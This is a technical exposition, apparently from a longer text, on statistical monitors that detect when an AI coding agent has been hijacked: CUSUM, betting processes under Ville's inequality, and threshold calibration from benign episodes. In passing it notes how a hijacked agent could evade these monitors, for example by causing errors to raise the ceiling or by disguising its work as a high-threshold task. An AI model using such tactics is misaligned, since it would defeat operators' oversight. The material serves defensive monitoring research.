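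In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in agents that store and reuse answers. Some of these systems count how often a stored answer succeeds or fails. When a fact changes, the successes counted before the change delay the removal of the outdated answer, sometimes forever.

The reset in CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, prevents this:

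C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + X_t − 0.10 − allowance).

The alarm sounds when C_t reaches a threshold h. C_t equals the largest rise in the total from any earlier point, so CUSUM in effect starts a new test at every step. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and on an endless stream one of them eventually raises a false alarm.

Statisticians therefore judge CUSUM by its average run length, the average number of benign steps before a false alarm. Suppose each step adds a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the score fits the changed process than the normal one. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the average run length is then at least e^h, where h is the alarm threshold. They use CUSUM to detect when a language model has settled on an answer and can stop reasoning.

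A similar result holds for the coding agent's scores. With an allowance of 0.05, the exponential bound limits the chance of a false alarm from any one starting point to about e^(−3.1h), which is 1 in 20,000 at h = 3.2. The average run length is then at least 20,000 steps. A related method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, gives a short proof:

1. Give each starting point a value of 1, and at every later step multiply it by e^(3.1 × (score − 0.15)). On benign steps, this product doesn't grow on average.
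2. Add up the values for all starting points so far. Since each step adds one new starting point, the expected total grows by at most 1 per step.
3. When the total first reaches 20,000, at least 20,000 steps must therefore have passed on average.
4. CUSUM tracks only the largest of these values, so it can't raise an alarm earlier.

An average run length doesn't by itself limit the false-alarm probability per episode. If half of all benign streams gave an alarm at the first step and the rest at step 40,000, the average would still be about 20,000. But for a 200-step episode, the union bound over 200 starting points limits the probability to 200/20,000, or 1%. At this threshold, CUSUM detects an agent averaging 0.30 about 22 steps after the hijacking begins, no matter when it begins. The Bernstein–Freedman line takes about 30 steps, and only if the sum is at zero when the attack begins.

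The allowance still has to be smaller than the excess to be detected. Zhou and colleagues describe a stored answer whose failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. A CUSUM that adds 1 for each failure and subtracts 1 for each success keeps drifting towards zero, because successes still outnumber failures. If each failure adds 7 instead, the CUSUM detects the change in 41 uses, where equal weights need 5.7 times as many, and it averages about 160,000 uses between false alarms. A monitor with an allowance of 0.05 has the same difficulty detecting the hijacked agent that averages 0.13.

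### Correlated scores shorten the average run

A CUSUM designed for independent scores gives false alarms too often when neighbouring scores are positively correlated. *The CHEWMA Chart*, a paper on climate monitoring for cultural heritage, describes charts that accumulate past data as particularly sensitive to such correlation.

The effect can be very large if the threshold is low. For independent scores with a bell-shaped distribution and an allowance of 0.05, a threshold of 0.8 gives an average run length of about 20,000 steps. If half of each score's excess carries over to the next, as in the earlier model, the average falls to roughly a hundred steps, by a Brownian-motion approximation. The guaranteed threshold of 3.2 keeps the average above 20,000 in this case, but the average drops to a few hundred if nine tenths of the excess carries over.

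Ignoring differences in risk between cases can also move the average run away from its target. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* reports simulations of charts set for an average run of 400. Standard charts that ignored these differences had averages from about 267 to 443, while adjusted charts stayed close to 400.

As with the plain sum, the operator can monitor prediction errors instead of scores. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017) show in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* that subtracting the carried-over part of the previous score reduces the problem to the independent case, provided that the process changes in level but not in correlation. But this subtraction also removes part of an attack's excess score. If half of each excess carries over, an agent averaging 0.30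 has an excess of only 0.10 per step in the prediction errors. After an allowance of 0.05, CUSUM gains 0.05 per step instead of 0.15 and takes three times as long to reach the same threshold.

Xu and colleagues defend using CUSUM on dependent data by citing a theorem that detectors of this type still find a change in the mean if the variance of a sum grows more slowly than the square of the number of terms. The theorem doesn't cover the average time to a false alarm. Its condition also excludes lasting task offsets, because their contribution to the variance grows with the square of the number of terms. A benign task whose scores average 0.18 adds 0.03 per step after the allowance is subtracted, so CUSUM reaches its threshold of 3.2 after about 107 steps.

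## Can a betting process control false alarms without knowing the variance?

A betting process can control false alarms without knowing the variance if the scores have a known range and the operator can name a ceiling that the benign conditional mean never exceeds. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, at every step, bets part of it that the next score will be above the ceiling. Each result multiplies the money, instead of being added to a running sum, and the monitor raises an alarm if the money ever reaches 100. On benign work, these bets at best break even on average, so by a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% for an episode of any length. This monitor can detect a hijacked agent in 10 steps where Kolmogorov's sum takes 71, but it also gives false alarms much sooner when the ceiling is wrong.

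### Ville's inequality

Let M_t be a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative. Its expected next value, given the history, is at most its present value. Then for any α between 0 and 1,

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at some step t) ≤ α.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Choose a number of steps n, and freeze the process when it first reaches 1/α. A frozen value no longer changes, so the frozen process is still a supermartingale, and its expected value at step n is at most 1.
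2. Episodes that have reached 1/α by step n contribute at least 1/α each to this average, and the others contribute at least zero. Hence P(reaching 1/α by step n) × 1/α ≤ 1.
3. The resulting limit, α, is the same for every n, so it also holds for an episode that never ends.

Kolmogorov's inequality needs a higher threshold for longer episodes because the total variance grows with length. Ville's inequality applies to a betting process whose expected value never exceeds 1, so the same threshold works for 200 steps or two million.

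Ville also proved a converse, which Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) explain for an event of probability α in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*. The probability of the event given the history so far, divided by α, is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 and reaches 1/α whenever the event happens. With a complete probability model of benign episodes, an operator could therefore write any alarm rule with a 1% false-alarm probability as a process that starts at 1 and triggers the alarm at 100.

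### Multiplying instead of adding

Write m for the ceiling and η_i for the bet at step i. The money after t steps is

K_t = [1 + η₁(X₁ − m)] × [1 + η₂(X₂ − m)] × … × [1 + η_t(X_t − m)].

The monitor must set each bet before the score arrives, and the bet must lie between 0 and 1/m. With m = 0.10 and a bet of 3, a score of 0 multiplies the money by 0.7. At the largest allowed bet, 10, a score of 0 would reduce the money to 0. A larger bet could make the money negative, so Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

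Given the history, the monitor already knows K_{t−1} and η_t. If μ_t is the conditional mean of the next score, the expected value of K_t is

K_{t−1} × [1 + η_t(μ_t − m)].

This is at most K_{t−1} whenever μ_t ≤ m, so an upper bound on the conditional mean is enough to make K a supermartingale. The argument uses neither the variance nor independence. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, let an adversary see each bet before choosing the distribution of the next score. The limit still holds as long as that distribution has the required mean.

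For the coding agent, m = 0.10, the bet is a constant 3 and the alarm sounds when the money reaches 100. The first three scores in the running example, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.05, multiply the money by 0.76, 1.6 and 0.85, so it goes from 1 to 0.76, then 1.22, then 1.03. If a hijacked agent scores 0.30 at every step from the start, the money grows by a factor of 1.6 each time. It reaches 69 after nine steps and 110 after ten, so the alarm sounds at step 10.

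Taking logarithms shows what happened to the variance. For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, so with a bet of 3

ln K_t ≈ 3S_t − 4.5Q_t,

where S_t is the running sum and Q_t is the sum of the squared deviations (X_i − 0.10)² so far. The money reaches 100 when S_t reaches about 1.5 + 1.5Q_t. This is again a line for the running sum, but its height depends on how much the scores have actually varied. For benign scores with a standard deviation of 0.10, it starts at 1.5 and rises to about 4.5 by step 200.

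Erratic scores therefore delay detection, but the false-alarm limit still holds. If the hijacked agent scores 1 on 30% of its steps and 0 on the rest, its mean is still 0.30, but the alarm takes about 32 steps on average instead of 10. The earlier mixture of quiet and noisy benign tasks raised the false-alarm rate at the Bernstein–Freedman line to 1.8%. The betting process stays within 1% on the same mixture because the conditional mean is 0.10 in every task.

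The limit is also much tighter than Kolmogorov's. For independent benign scores with a standard deviation of 0.10, a Brownian-motion approximation puts the false-alarm probability over 200 steps at about 0.8%, compared with practically zero at Kolmogorov's line of 14.1. An operator who reviews episodes after they finish can use some of the remaining slack. Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, compare the final value with a random fraction of the usual threshold. An episode that ends with 30 units has a 30% chance of an alarm, and the total false-alarm probability still can't exceed 1%. But two reviewers of the same episode could reach different verdicts.

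### Why the factors have this form

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that, with the right bets, K_t can equal any process that starts at 1, never goes negative and is a martingale for every sequence of scores between 0 and 1 whose conditional mean is always m. The theorem covers only martingales, so it doesn't describe every possible test.

A short argument makes the result plausible. Suppose a score of x multiplies the monitor's money by f(x), and an agent's next score is either a < m or b > m, with probabilities that make the mean m. The bet is fair only if the average of f is 1, so (m, 1) must lie on the line through (a, f(a)) and (b, f(b)). This must hold for every such a and b, so all points (x, f(x)) lie on one line through (m, 1). Hence f(x) = 1 + η(x − m), and the operator can choose only the slope η.

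*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* has a related theorem for systems with finitely many possible next states. The model of normal behaviour gives a set of possible distributions for the next state, such as all distributions whose probabilities lie within given intervals. For every valid monitor, there is a betting monitor that raises its alarm no later on every run the model allows. An operator who knows more about benign scores than a ceiling on their mean can use other factors, such as density ratios learned from past episodes.

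### Choosing the ceiling

Scores on the harmless password task from earlier average 0.18 per step, well above a ceiling of 0.10. With a bet of 3 and the usual standard deviation, the money grows by about 20% a step and triggers a false alarm after about 25 steps. Kolmogorov's sum takes 177 steps to trigger a false alarm on the same task because its alarm threshold is much higher.

Differences between tasks have the same effect. If task offsets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, more than a third of benign episodes end in a false alarm with the ceiling at 0.10, compared with 8% for the line at 14.1.

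Raising the ceiling corrects this, and the drawback is modest because the money compounds. The table keeps the bet at 3 and the alarm threshold at 100. For Kolmogorov's sum, the ceiling is subtracted from each score.

| Ceiling | Betting alarm, constant scores of 0.30 | Kolmogorov alarm, same scores | Betting on a benign task averaging 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | step 10 | step 71 | false alarm after about 25 steps |
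| 0.15 | step 13 | step 94 | false alarm after about 95 steps |
| 0.20 | step 18 | step 141 | at most 1% |
| 0.25 | step 33 | none in 200 steps | at most 1% |

The last column assumes that the task's conditional mean stays at 0.18. With the ceiling at 0.20, the bell-shaped task offsets produce false alarms in about 1% of benign episodes, and detection is still much faster than with Kolmogorov's sum at its original setting. For the strong attack in the table, the operator can therefore give up much of the speed gained from betting to protect against a wrong benign model.

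Raising the ceiling makes weak attacks harder to detect. With a ceiling of 0.10, the hijacked agent whose scores average 0.13 triggers the alarm within 200 steps in more than nine out of ten episodes. With a ceiling of 0.20, the same agent counts as benign, and the monitor detects it in at most 1% of episodes.

The ceiling can also change from step to step, as long as the monitor sets it before seeing that step's score. For example, it can depend on whether the last command failed. But a hijacked agent could then cause errors on purpose to raise the ceiling, just as it could with predicted means.

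### Choosing the bets

The bets affect only how fast the monitor detects an attack. With constant scores of 0.30, a bet of 1 triggers the alarm in 26 steps and a bet of 5 in 7. A bet of 10 needs only 5 steps, but the first score of 0 reduces the money to zero, and the monitor can then never raise an alarm.

Because gains multiply, the usual aim is to make the logarithm of the money grow as fast as possible, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. For weak attacks, the best bet is roughly the average excess over the ceiling divided by the average squared excess. For the agent that averages 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.10, this is 0.03/0.0109, or about 2.8, so the bet of 3 suits it well. An operator doesn't know the attack in advance, and researchers have proposed several ways around this:

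- Waudby-Smith and Ramdas estimate the variance from past scores and let the bets shrink as the episode goes on. For a 1% limit in the running example, their formula gives a bet of about 3.6 at step 10 and 1.4 at step 100. A bad variance estimate makes the bets less effective but leaves the false-alarm limit intact.
- *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* includes a rule that divides the total past excess by twice the total squared excess, and bets nothing while past scores average at or below the ceiling. With constant scores of 0.30, the rule sits out the first step, then bets 2.5 each time and reaches 100 at step 13.
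- A monitor can divide its money among several bet sizes and track the total. With ten sizes, the share on a bet of 3 has to grow to 1,000 times its starting value instead of 100, which delays the alarm from step 10 to step 15 at the latest.

When the episode has a known length, the bets can depend on the time left. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas start from the most powerful test for bell-shaped data with a fixed number of observations, and choose bets that follow the chance that this test will end in a rejection. If p is the present money divided by the alarm threshold, r the number of steps left and v the estimated variance, the bet is

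φ(z_p) / (p√(rv)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and z_p is the point with probability p to its left. For a 1% limit, 200 steps and v = 0.01, the first bet is about 1.9. If the money has fallen to 0.1 with 50 steps left, the bet rises to about 4.8. The monitor takes more risk as its remaining chances run out.

The resulting confidence intervals remain valid when scores depend on the past. If the scores are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the width of the intervals approaches that of bell-curve intervals as the number of scores grows. Earlier betting methods that were also valid for dependent scores gave wider intervals. A betting process can therefore approach the power of the bell-curve approximation in long episodes while keeping a guarantee at every step.

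The bets may depend on any information, including the agent's latest action, but the ceiling must then hold conditional on that information. For example, if a monitor bets heavily only when the agent opens a credentials file, the ceiling must be valid for those actions.

### Attacks that begin late

A constant bet loses money while the agent's scores are low. After a hundred steps with a score of 0.02, a bet of 3 has reduced a starting capital of 1 to about a trillionth. If the agent then scores 0.30 at every step, the alarm takes 69 more steps to trigger.

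The monitor can fix this by starting a new betting process, with one unit of its own, before every step. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo named monitors of this kind e-detectors in 2023. The monitor can add up the money in all the processes, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, or follow the largest amount, as in CUSUM. The earlier proof for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure still applies, so an alarm at 20,000 keeps the chance of a false alarm in a 200-step episode to at most 1%. If the monitor uses the total, constant scores of 0.30 now trigger the alarm within 19 steps of the start of an attack. This is about as quick as the earlier CUSUM based on exponential bounds, and the operator no longer has to know the variance.

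An e-detector on an endless stream will in general give a false alarm eventually. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* describes restarts that avoid this by funding every new process from the original unit of money. The monitor keeps part of the unit in reserve and gives process j, counting from zero, a share of 6/(π²(j + 1)²). These shares add up to 1, so the total money, including the reserve, is still a supermartingale that starts at 1, and the false-alarm limit holds for as long as the monitor runs.

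The added delay is small because money grows exponentially during an attack. Suppose the coding agent's monitor starts a new process every 20 steps. The one that starts at step 1,000 receives about 0.0002 units and has to multiply them by 430,000 to reach 100. If its money grows by a factor of 1.6 per step, that takes 28 steps. A process that starts at step 100,000 takes 48 steps. With the same lifetime limit, the line that rose by a tenth of a unit per step needed about 1,000 steps to detect an attack that began at step 1,000.

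### Betting monitors for controlled systems

In 2026 several groups applied betting to systems that act or make decisions over time. The work on supermartingale certificates concerns controllers for physical systems. A certificate is a function of the system's state that should fall by a set amount on average at each step. This average fall proves, for instance, that a robot will reach its target. The null hypothesis, under which any alarm is false, is that the average fall occurs after every history. The monitor scores any shortfall, and under the null hypothesis the score has a conditional mean of at most zero.

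In tests with a false-alarm limit of 5%, bets based equally on all past scores led to an alarm in 29.7% of runs across 18 disturbed control settings. Bets that gave more weight to scores from similar states raised this to 83.8%. In one setting, a building lost 8% more heat than its model allowed. The similar-state bets detected this in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, and the other two methods never did. The certificate failed only in some states and held on average, so pooling scores from all states gave no reason to bet.

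*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* tests a different null hypothesis, that the distribution of the next state always lies within the set allowed by the model. The experiments covered 925 combinations of system, disturbance and model. In the 148 where the model was right, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit. In the others, the new monitor, which averages 300 betting rules, missed 5.0% of the runs detected by an ideal monitor given the true system. Two older designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%.

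An example from the same work shows why the older designs were slower. An agent moves along a line of 13 cells while an unmodelled wind pushes it to the right. A monitor given the wind's effect in advance would need about 130 steps to raise an alarm. One that learned each cell's behaviour separately took about 2,100 steps, and one that used the cells' coordinates took about 350 because it could combine evidence from the whole line.

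### Strategic agents

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a monitor for players in a repeated game. The null hypothesis is that every round is an independent draw from the same Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain on average by being the only one to switch actions. For each player and each alternative action, the monitor runs a betting process that grows when the alternative would have earned more. With a false-alarm limit α, the alarm sounds when any process reaches the number of player–action pairs divided by α. In a game with two players, two actions each and a limit of 20%, that threshold is 20.

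If an alternative would have earned 0.1 more per round, on payoffs between 0 and 1, their theorem limits the average wait to about 8,500 rounds. This limit is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the advantage, so small advantages take a very long time to detect. The null hypothesis assumes independence, which is more than the proof needs. Ville's inequality requires only that no alternative be profitable on average given the history, so players may adapt to one another as long as this holds.

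Checking for equilibrium takes too much computation in games where the situation changes with the players' moves. Gauthier and colleagues instead test whether players follow a specified policy. They bet using the ratio of an action's probability under a suspected policy to its probability under the specified one. In simulated games of soccer and pursuit, halving the deviation from the specified policy made detection take about four times as long.

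### AI services

A company that pays for a strong language model may worry that the provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper one. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) designs payments for a client who can leave at any time. When the client knows only the promised quality, the null hypothesis is that the expected quality of the next answer is always at least that level, whatever the history. The money in the betting process grows when an answer is worse than promised, and the provider is paid if that money is at most 1/α when the client leaves. An honest provider then loses the payment with probability at most α, no matter how the client decides when to leave.

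The researchers took success rates from a leaderboard for coding agents, where Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% for less than a third of the cost. If the client pays for each success and leaves after the first, the provider earns more by using the cheaper model, whatever the price. The contract with the smallest maximum payment avoids this by paying only if the evidence does not favour the cheaper model. This contract corresponds to α = 1, so Ville's inequality gives the honest provider no protection, and lowering α requires a larger maximum payment. Evidence also builds slowly at these success rates. If the provider always used the cheaper model, the money would take about 186 tasks to reach 100, even with the best constant bet.

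In all these examples, someone has to supply the promised level, the model or the ceiling. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, calculate the ceiling from data. Their system answers each question with a set of candidate answers, and a miss is a set that omits the correct one. Whenever the operator changes the model or the documents, the system draws fresh labelled questions and uses them to calculate a ceiling on the miss rate that holds with high probability. The null hypothesis is that the miss rate stays at or below the current ceiling. The chance of a false alarm is at most the betting limit plus a total allowance for wrong ceilings, however often the operator changes the system.

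With 100 labelled questions, a target miss rate of 10% and a 1.25% chance of being wrong, the ceiling is 17.5%, because it has to allow for the error that comes with limited data. Dubey and Huo replayed recorded scores from Qwen2.5 models with a total error limit of 5%. The monitor still raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 sequences with a harmful change, and in none of the 222 with a harmless change or no change.

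This method suits a question-answering service because each question is independent of the earlier ones, so a ceiling on the average miss rate also applies to the next question. But a coding agent's next score comes from the same task as the last one, so even a perfect estimate of the overall average would give a ceiling that is too low throughout a task like the password replacement.

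## Can the threshold be set from complete benign episodes?

The operator can set the threshold from complete benign episodes if there are enough of them and the agent's future work resembles them. The operator records the highest running sum in each episode and sets the threshold from these maxima. With 99 episodes, this keeps the false-alarm probability to 1% on average. With 299, the operator can be 95% confident that the chosen threshold keeps it to 1% or less. The steps within an episode may depend on one another in any way, and the operator doesn't need to know their conditional means or variances.

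### One number per episode

Suppose the coding agent has finished 99 harmless tasks. The monitor computes the running sum after every step, and the operator records only the highest value from each task, such as 0.8 for a spelling correction or 16.3 for a password replacement. A threshold of 5 would have caused a false alarm in exactly those tasks whose recorded value is above 5.

Each episode's maximum already includes the effects of retries, repeated reading of the same transcript and differences between tasks, so the operator doesn't have to model them. In the earlier example with bell-shaped task offsets, a 1% limit required a threshold of about 23.5, and the operator had to know the offsets' distribution to calculate it. A large set of past maxima would give nearly the same threshold without that knowledge.

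The method assumes that the calibration episodes and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). This holds if the episodes are independent runs of the same agent on tasks from the same source. It also holds if the tasks are picked at random without repeats from a fixed list, although they are then not independent.

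*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to an image generator that turns noise into a picture in 18 steps. The alarm warns that the picture will copy a training image. The paper compares a single threshold for the maximum score with separate thresholds for each step, which requires dividing the false-alarm limit among the steps. For a 5% limit, the separate thresholds need at least 359 calibration runs, while the single threshold needs at least 19. With 200 steps and a 1% limit, the same formulas give 19,999 and 99. Separate thresholds are also stricter than necessary, because they rely on the union bound and scores at neighbouring steps tend to cross their thresholds together.

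The threshold can change from step to step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), on detecting failures in robots, sets such a threshold using each successful run's largest departure from the average score profile. The operator of the coding agent could do the same with the running sum, using separate episodes to estimate the profile. Jing and colleagues require the scoring method to be fixed before calibration, so an operator who tries ten monitors on the calibration episodes and keeps the one with the lowest threshold loses the guarantee.

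### Why 99 episodes are enough

Suppose the threshold is the highest of the 99 benign episodes' maxima. If a new benign episode is exchangeable with those 99, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it ranks highest and triggers a false alarm is therefore 1/100.

In general, let n be the number of calibration episodes and α the accepted false-alarm probability. Sort the maxima from lowest to highest and set the line at number

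k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The new maximum exceeds this line only if it ranks above place k among all n + 1, which has probability at most 1 − k/(n + 1), and this is never more than α. With 999 episodes and a 1% limit, k is 990, so the line is at the tenth-highest maximum. With 98 episodes, k is 99. The list has no 99th entry, so no finite line carries the guarantee.

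Setting the threshold so that exactly 1% of the calibration episodes exceed it gives a false-alarm probability above 1%. With 100 episodes, this threshold is the second-highest maximum, and a new episode exceeds it with probability 2/101, or nearly 2%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns against setting classifier thresholds this way.

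Ties don't weaken the false-alarm limit, provided that the sum has to exceed the threshold and not just equal it. But they can prevent a monitor from ever raising an alarm. If a monitor's only possible results are "low", "medium" and "high", and more than 1% of benign episodes reach "high", the threshold has to be "high", which nothing can exceed. Coarse scores of this kind left 25 of 48 monitors in *PrefixGuard* (2026) without a single alarm.

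The 1% limit is an average over all the sets of calibration episodes the operator might have collected. If a particular set of 99 happens to have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low. For independent episodes without ties, the true false-alarm probability is above 1% in 37% of calibrations and above 3% in 5% of them. An operator who sets the threshold once and uses it for thousands of episodes will have the same error in all of them.

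### Confidence in the chosen line

Sadhuka and colleagues use a stricter rule, which limits the chance of ending up with a bad line. The operator chooses the false-alarm limit α and a second number, δ, which is the accepted chance that the line fails to meet it. For 95% confidence, δ is 5%. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Record the maximum of each of the n benign calibration episodes.
2. If (1 − α)ⁿ is greater than δ, there are too few episodes. Set the line at infinity, so that the monitor never raises an alarm.
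3. Otherwise, sort the maxima from lowest to highest.
4. Find the smallest k for which a binomial count, with n trials and success probability 1 − α, reaches k or more with probability at most δ.
5. Set the line at maximum number k.

Let q be the lowest line that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. The chosen line is too low only if it is below q, which means that at least k of the n maxima are below q. Each maximum is below q with probability at most 1 − α, so step 4 ensures that the probability of choosing too low a line is at most δ.

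The operator needs the fewest episodes when the threshold is set at the highest of the n episode maxima. That threshold is too low only if all n maxima are below q. For a 1% false-alarm limit, the chance of this is at most 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A 0.1% limit requires 2,995 episodes. In general, the minimum is log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the false-alarm limit and δ is the accepted chance that the threshold is too low. For 95% confidence, this is about 3/α. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the same formula for classifiers.

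The table compares the two rules for a 1% limit. The last column gives the median line for the running example with independent scores, using the bell-curve approximation.

| Calibration episodes | Maxima above the line, average rule | Maxima above the line, 95% confidence | Median line, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | no finite line | none |
| 299 | 2 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 | 4.0 |
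| 3,000 | 29 | 20 | 3.8 |

With a threshold of 4.3, the alarm sounds at about step 22 for a hijacked agent whose scores average 0.30, compared with step 71 for the threshold from Kolmogorov's inequality. The extra confidence leaves part of the false-alarm allowance unused, since the average false-alarm probability with 299 episodes is only 1 in 300.

The binomial rule also gives a guarantee on average, because the overall false-alarm probability is at most α + δ. Sadhuka and colleagues assign nine tenths of this total to α and one tenth to δ. With that split, a total of 1% requires 765 episodes. The rank method needs fewer, so it is the better choice for an operator who only wants the average guarantee.

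Gao points out that the binomial rule needs independent episodes, not just exchangeable ones. If the agent attempts each of 30 tasks ten times, the operator has 300 episodes but only 30 independent tasks. For one set of web tasks, Gao counted each task once and had 23 independent cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit at 95% confidence, so Gao set no threshold.

### Conformal risk control

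Schirmer and colleagues choose the line by counting how many calibration episodes would have triggered an alarm. Their monitor looks at the latest score instead of a running sum, but the rule is the same for both. If A is the number of benign calibration episodes whose maximum exceeds a given line, the operator takes the lowest line for which

(A + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator counts the new episode as if it would trigger an alarm. With 99 episodes and a 1% limit, A must be zero, so the line is again at the highest maximum. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced this rule and showed that for yes-or-no errors it always gives the same line as the ranks.

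It also works for errors of different sizes. Suppose an alarm ends the episode, and the operator wants to limit the share of benign work that is lost. An alarm at step 100 of 200 loses half the episode, and one at step 180 loses a tenth. The operator replaces A with the sum of these losses. With 999 calibration episodes, the losses can total at most 9, which is equivalent to 18 episodes stopping halfway. The expected loss on a new benign episode is then at most 1%.

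This rule only works if raising the threshold never increases the loss. If an alarm makes the agent start over, a higher threshold can increase the loss by delaying the alarm from, say, step 100 to step 180, which wastes more work. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule's expected loss can then be close to the largest possible. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one.

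To be more confident in a particular line, Schirmer and colleagues calculate an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm probability at each candidate line and choose the most sensitive line whose bound is within the limit. Their bound also covers losses of different sizes, but for yes-or-no alarms it is slightly stricter than the binomial rule. With 1,000 episodes, a 1% limit and 95% confidence, it allows three maxima above the line instead of four.

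The same calculation can limit missed attacks, but it then gives no limit on false alarms. The operator collects episodes known to be harmful and sets the threshold low enough that a new harmful episode is unlikely to stay below it. The exchangeability assumption is harder to defend here, because attackers can change their methods after the operator has collected the examples.

### A better statistic than the running sum

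Calibration works for any number that the monitor can compute from the scores so far. Sadhuka and colleagues use a ratio:

M_t = (likelihood of the first t scores in a failed run) / (likelihood of the same scores in a successful run).

For example, suppose that scores above 0.20 occur at 30% of steps in failed runs and 10% in successful ones, and that steps are independent. A high score multiplies the ratio by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a low score multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so the ratio is a fair betting process. In a failed run, the ratio's logarithm grows by an average of 0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.154 per step, so the ratio reaches 100 after about 30 steps.

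No other fair multipliers make the money grow faster on average in failed runs. If a high score multiplied the money by 2, a low score would have to multiply it by 0.89 to keep the bet fair, and reaching 100 would take about 37 steps. These multipliers would be the best choice if 20% of scores in failed runs were high. Every fair choice is best for some assumed distribution of scores in failed runs. Its average logarithmic growth falls short of the maximum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the assumed one, which is never negative. The same argument covers dependent scores, because the ratio uses the whole score history.

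This proof compares processes that all have to reach the same threshold. Calibration gives each statistic its own threshold, so the ratio isn't guaranteed to detect the most failures. Schirmer and colleagues got earlier alarms by calibrating the plain scores.

The operator doesn't know either likelihood, but Bayes' rule turns the problem into one of prediction:

M_t = [P(failure | scores so far) / P(success | scores so far)] × [P(success) / P(failure)].

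Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate classifier for each step, usually a logistic regression, to predict from the scores so far whether a run will succeed. If 80% of all runs succeed and the classifier estimates a 60% chance of failure, the ratio is (0.6/0.4) × (0.8/0.2) = 6. They train the classifiers on half of their labelled runs and set the threshold with the other half. Training requires examples of failed runs, which a plain running sum doesn't need because it can be calibrated on benign runs alone.

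With exact likelihoods, Ville's inequality would put the line at 100 for a 1% limit without any calibration. Estimated likelihoods can break that guarantee. If the estimated multipliers in the example were 3.3 and 0.80, their average in successful runs would be 0.33 + 0.72 = 1.05 instead of 1. The ratio would no longer be a fair bet, and the provable limit for a line at 100 would rise to about 4%. A calibrated line avoids this problem because the operator computes the same flawed ratio on successful runs. Errors that inflate the ratio also inflate the recorded maxima, which raises the line. This is why the runs that set the line have to be separate from those that trained the classifiers.

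Accurate probabilities are not enough either. Sadhuka and colleagues describe a verifier that gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance, where both estimates are accurate. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever the estimated chance of success is below 1%. Of 100,000 runs, 99,000 get the low estimate and 495 of them succeed, while 500 of the other 1,000 succeed. The alarm interrupts 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half.

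### One line for all tasks

The guarantee covers the whole mix of tasks, so one kind of task can have many more false alarms than another. Suppose one benign episode in 50 is a password replacement with an average score of 0.18, and the rest are ordinary tasks with independent scores. The running sum reaches about 16 in a typical password episode and rarely exceeds 4 in the others. A threshold that gives false alarms in exactly 1% of all episodes is therefore about 16, and it interrupts half of the password replacements and almost nothing else. In one of Gao's tests, the false-alarm rate was 14% on tasks in the messaging app Slack but under 3% overall.

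The password tasks also slow detection on all other tasks. With the line at 16, the alarm for a hijacked agent whose scores average 0.30 sounds at about step 80. If the operator calibrates the two kinds of task separately, the line for ordinary tasks falls to 3.6 and the alarm sounds at about step 19. The line for password tasks rises to about 19.3, and detection there takes about 97 steps.

Each kind of task then needs its own calibration episodes. Twenty kinds would require 5,980 episodes for a 1% false-alarm limit at 95% confidence. The operator also has to classify the task from the user's request. If the classification depended on what the agent does later, a hijacked agent could make its work look like a password replacement to get the higher threshold.

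Subdividing the tasks, however finely, does not give a guarantee for every individual task. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs that prediction intervals must have infinite average length if a method makes no assumptions about the data and still covers every individual case at the promised rate. For a monitor, the equivalent would be a threshold too high to be useful.

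### When the calibration no longer applies

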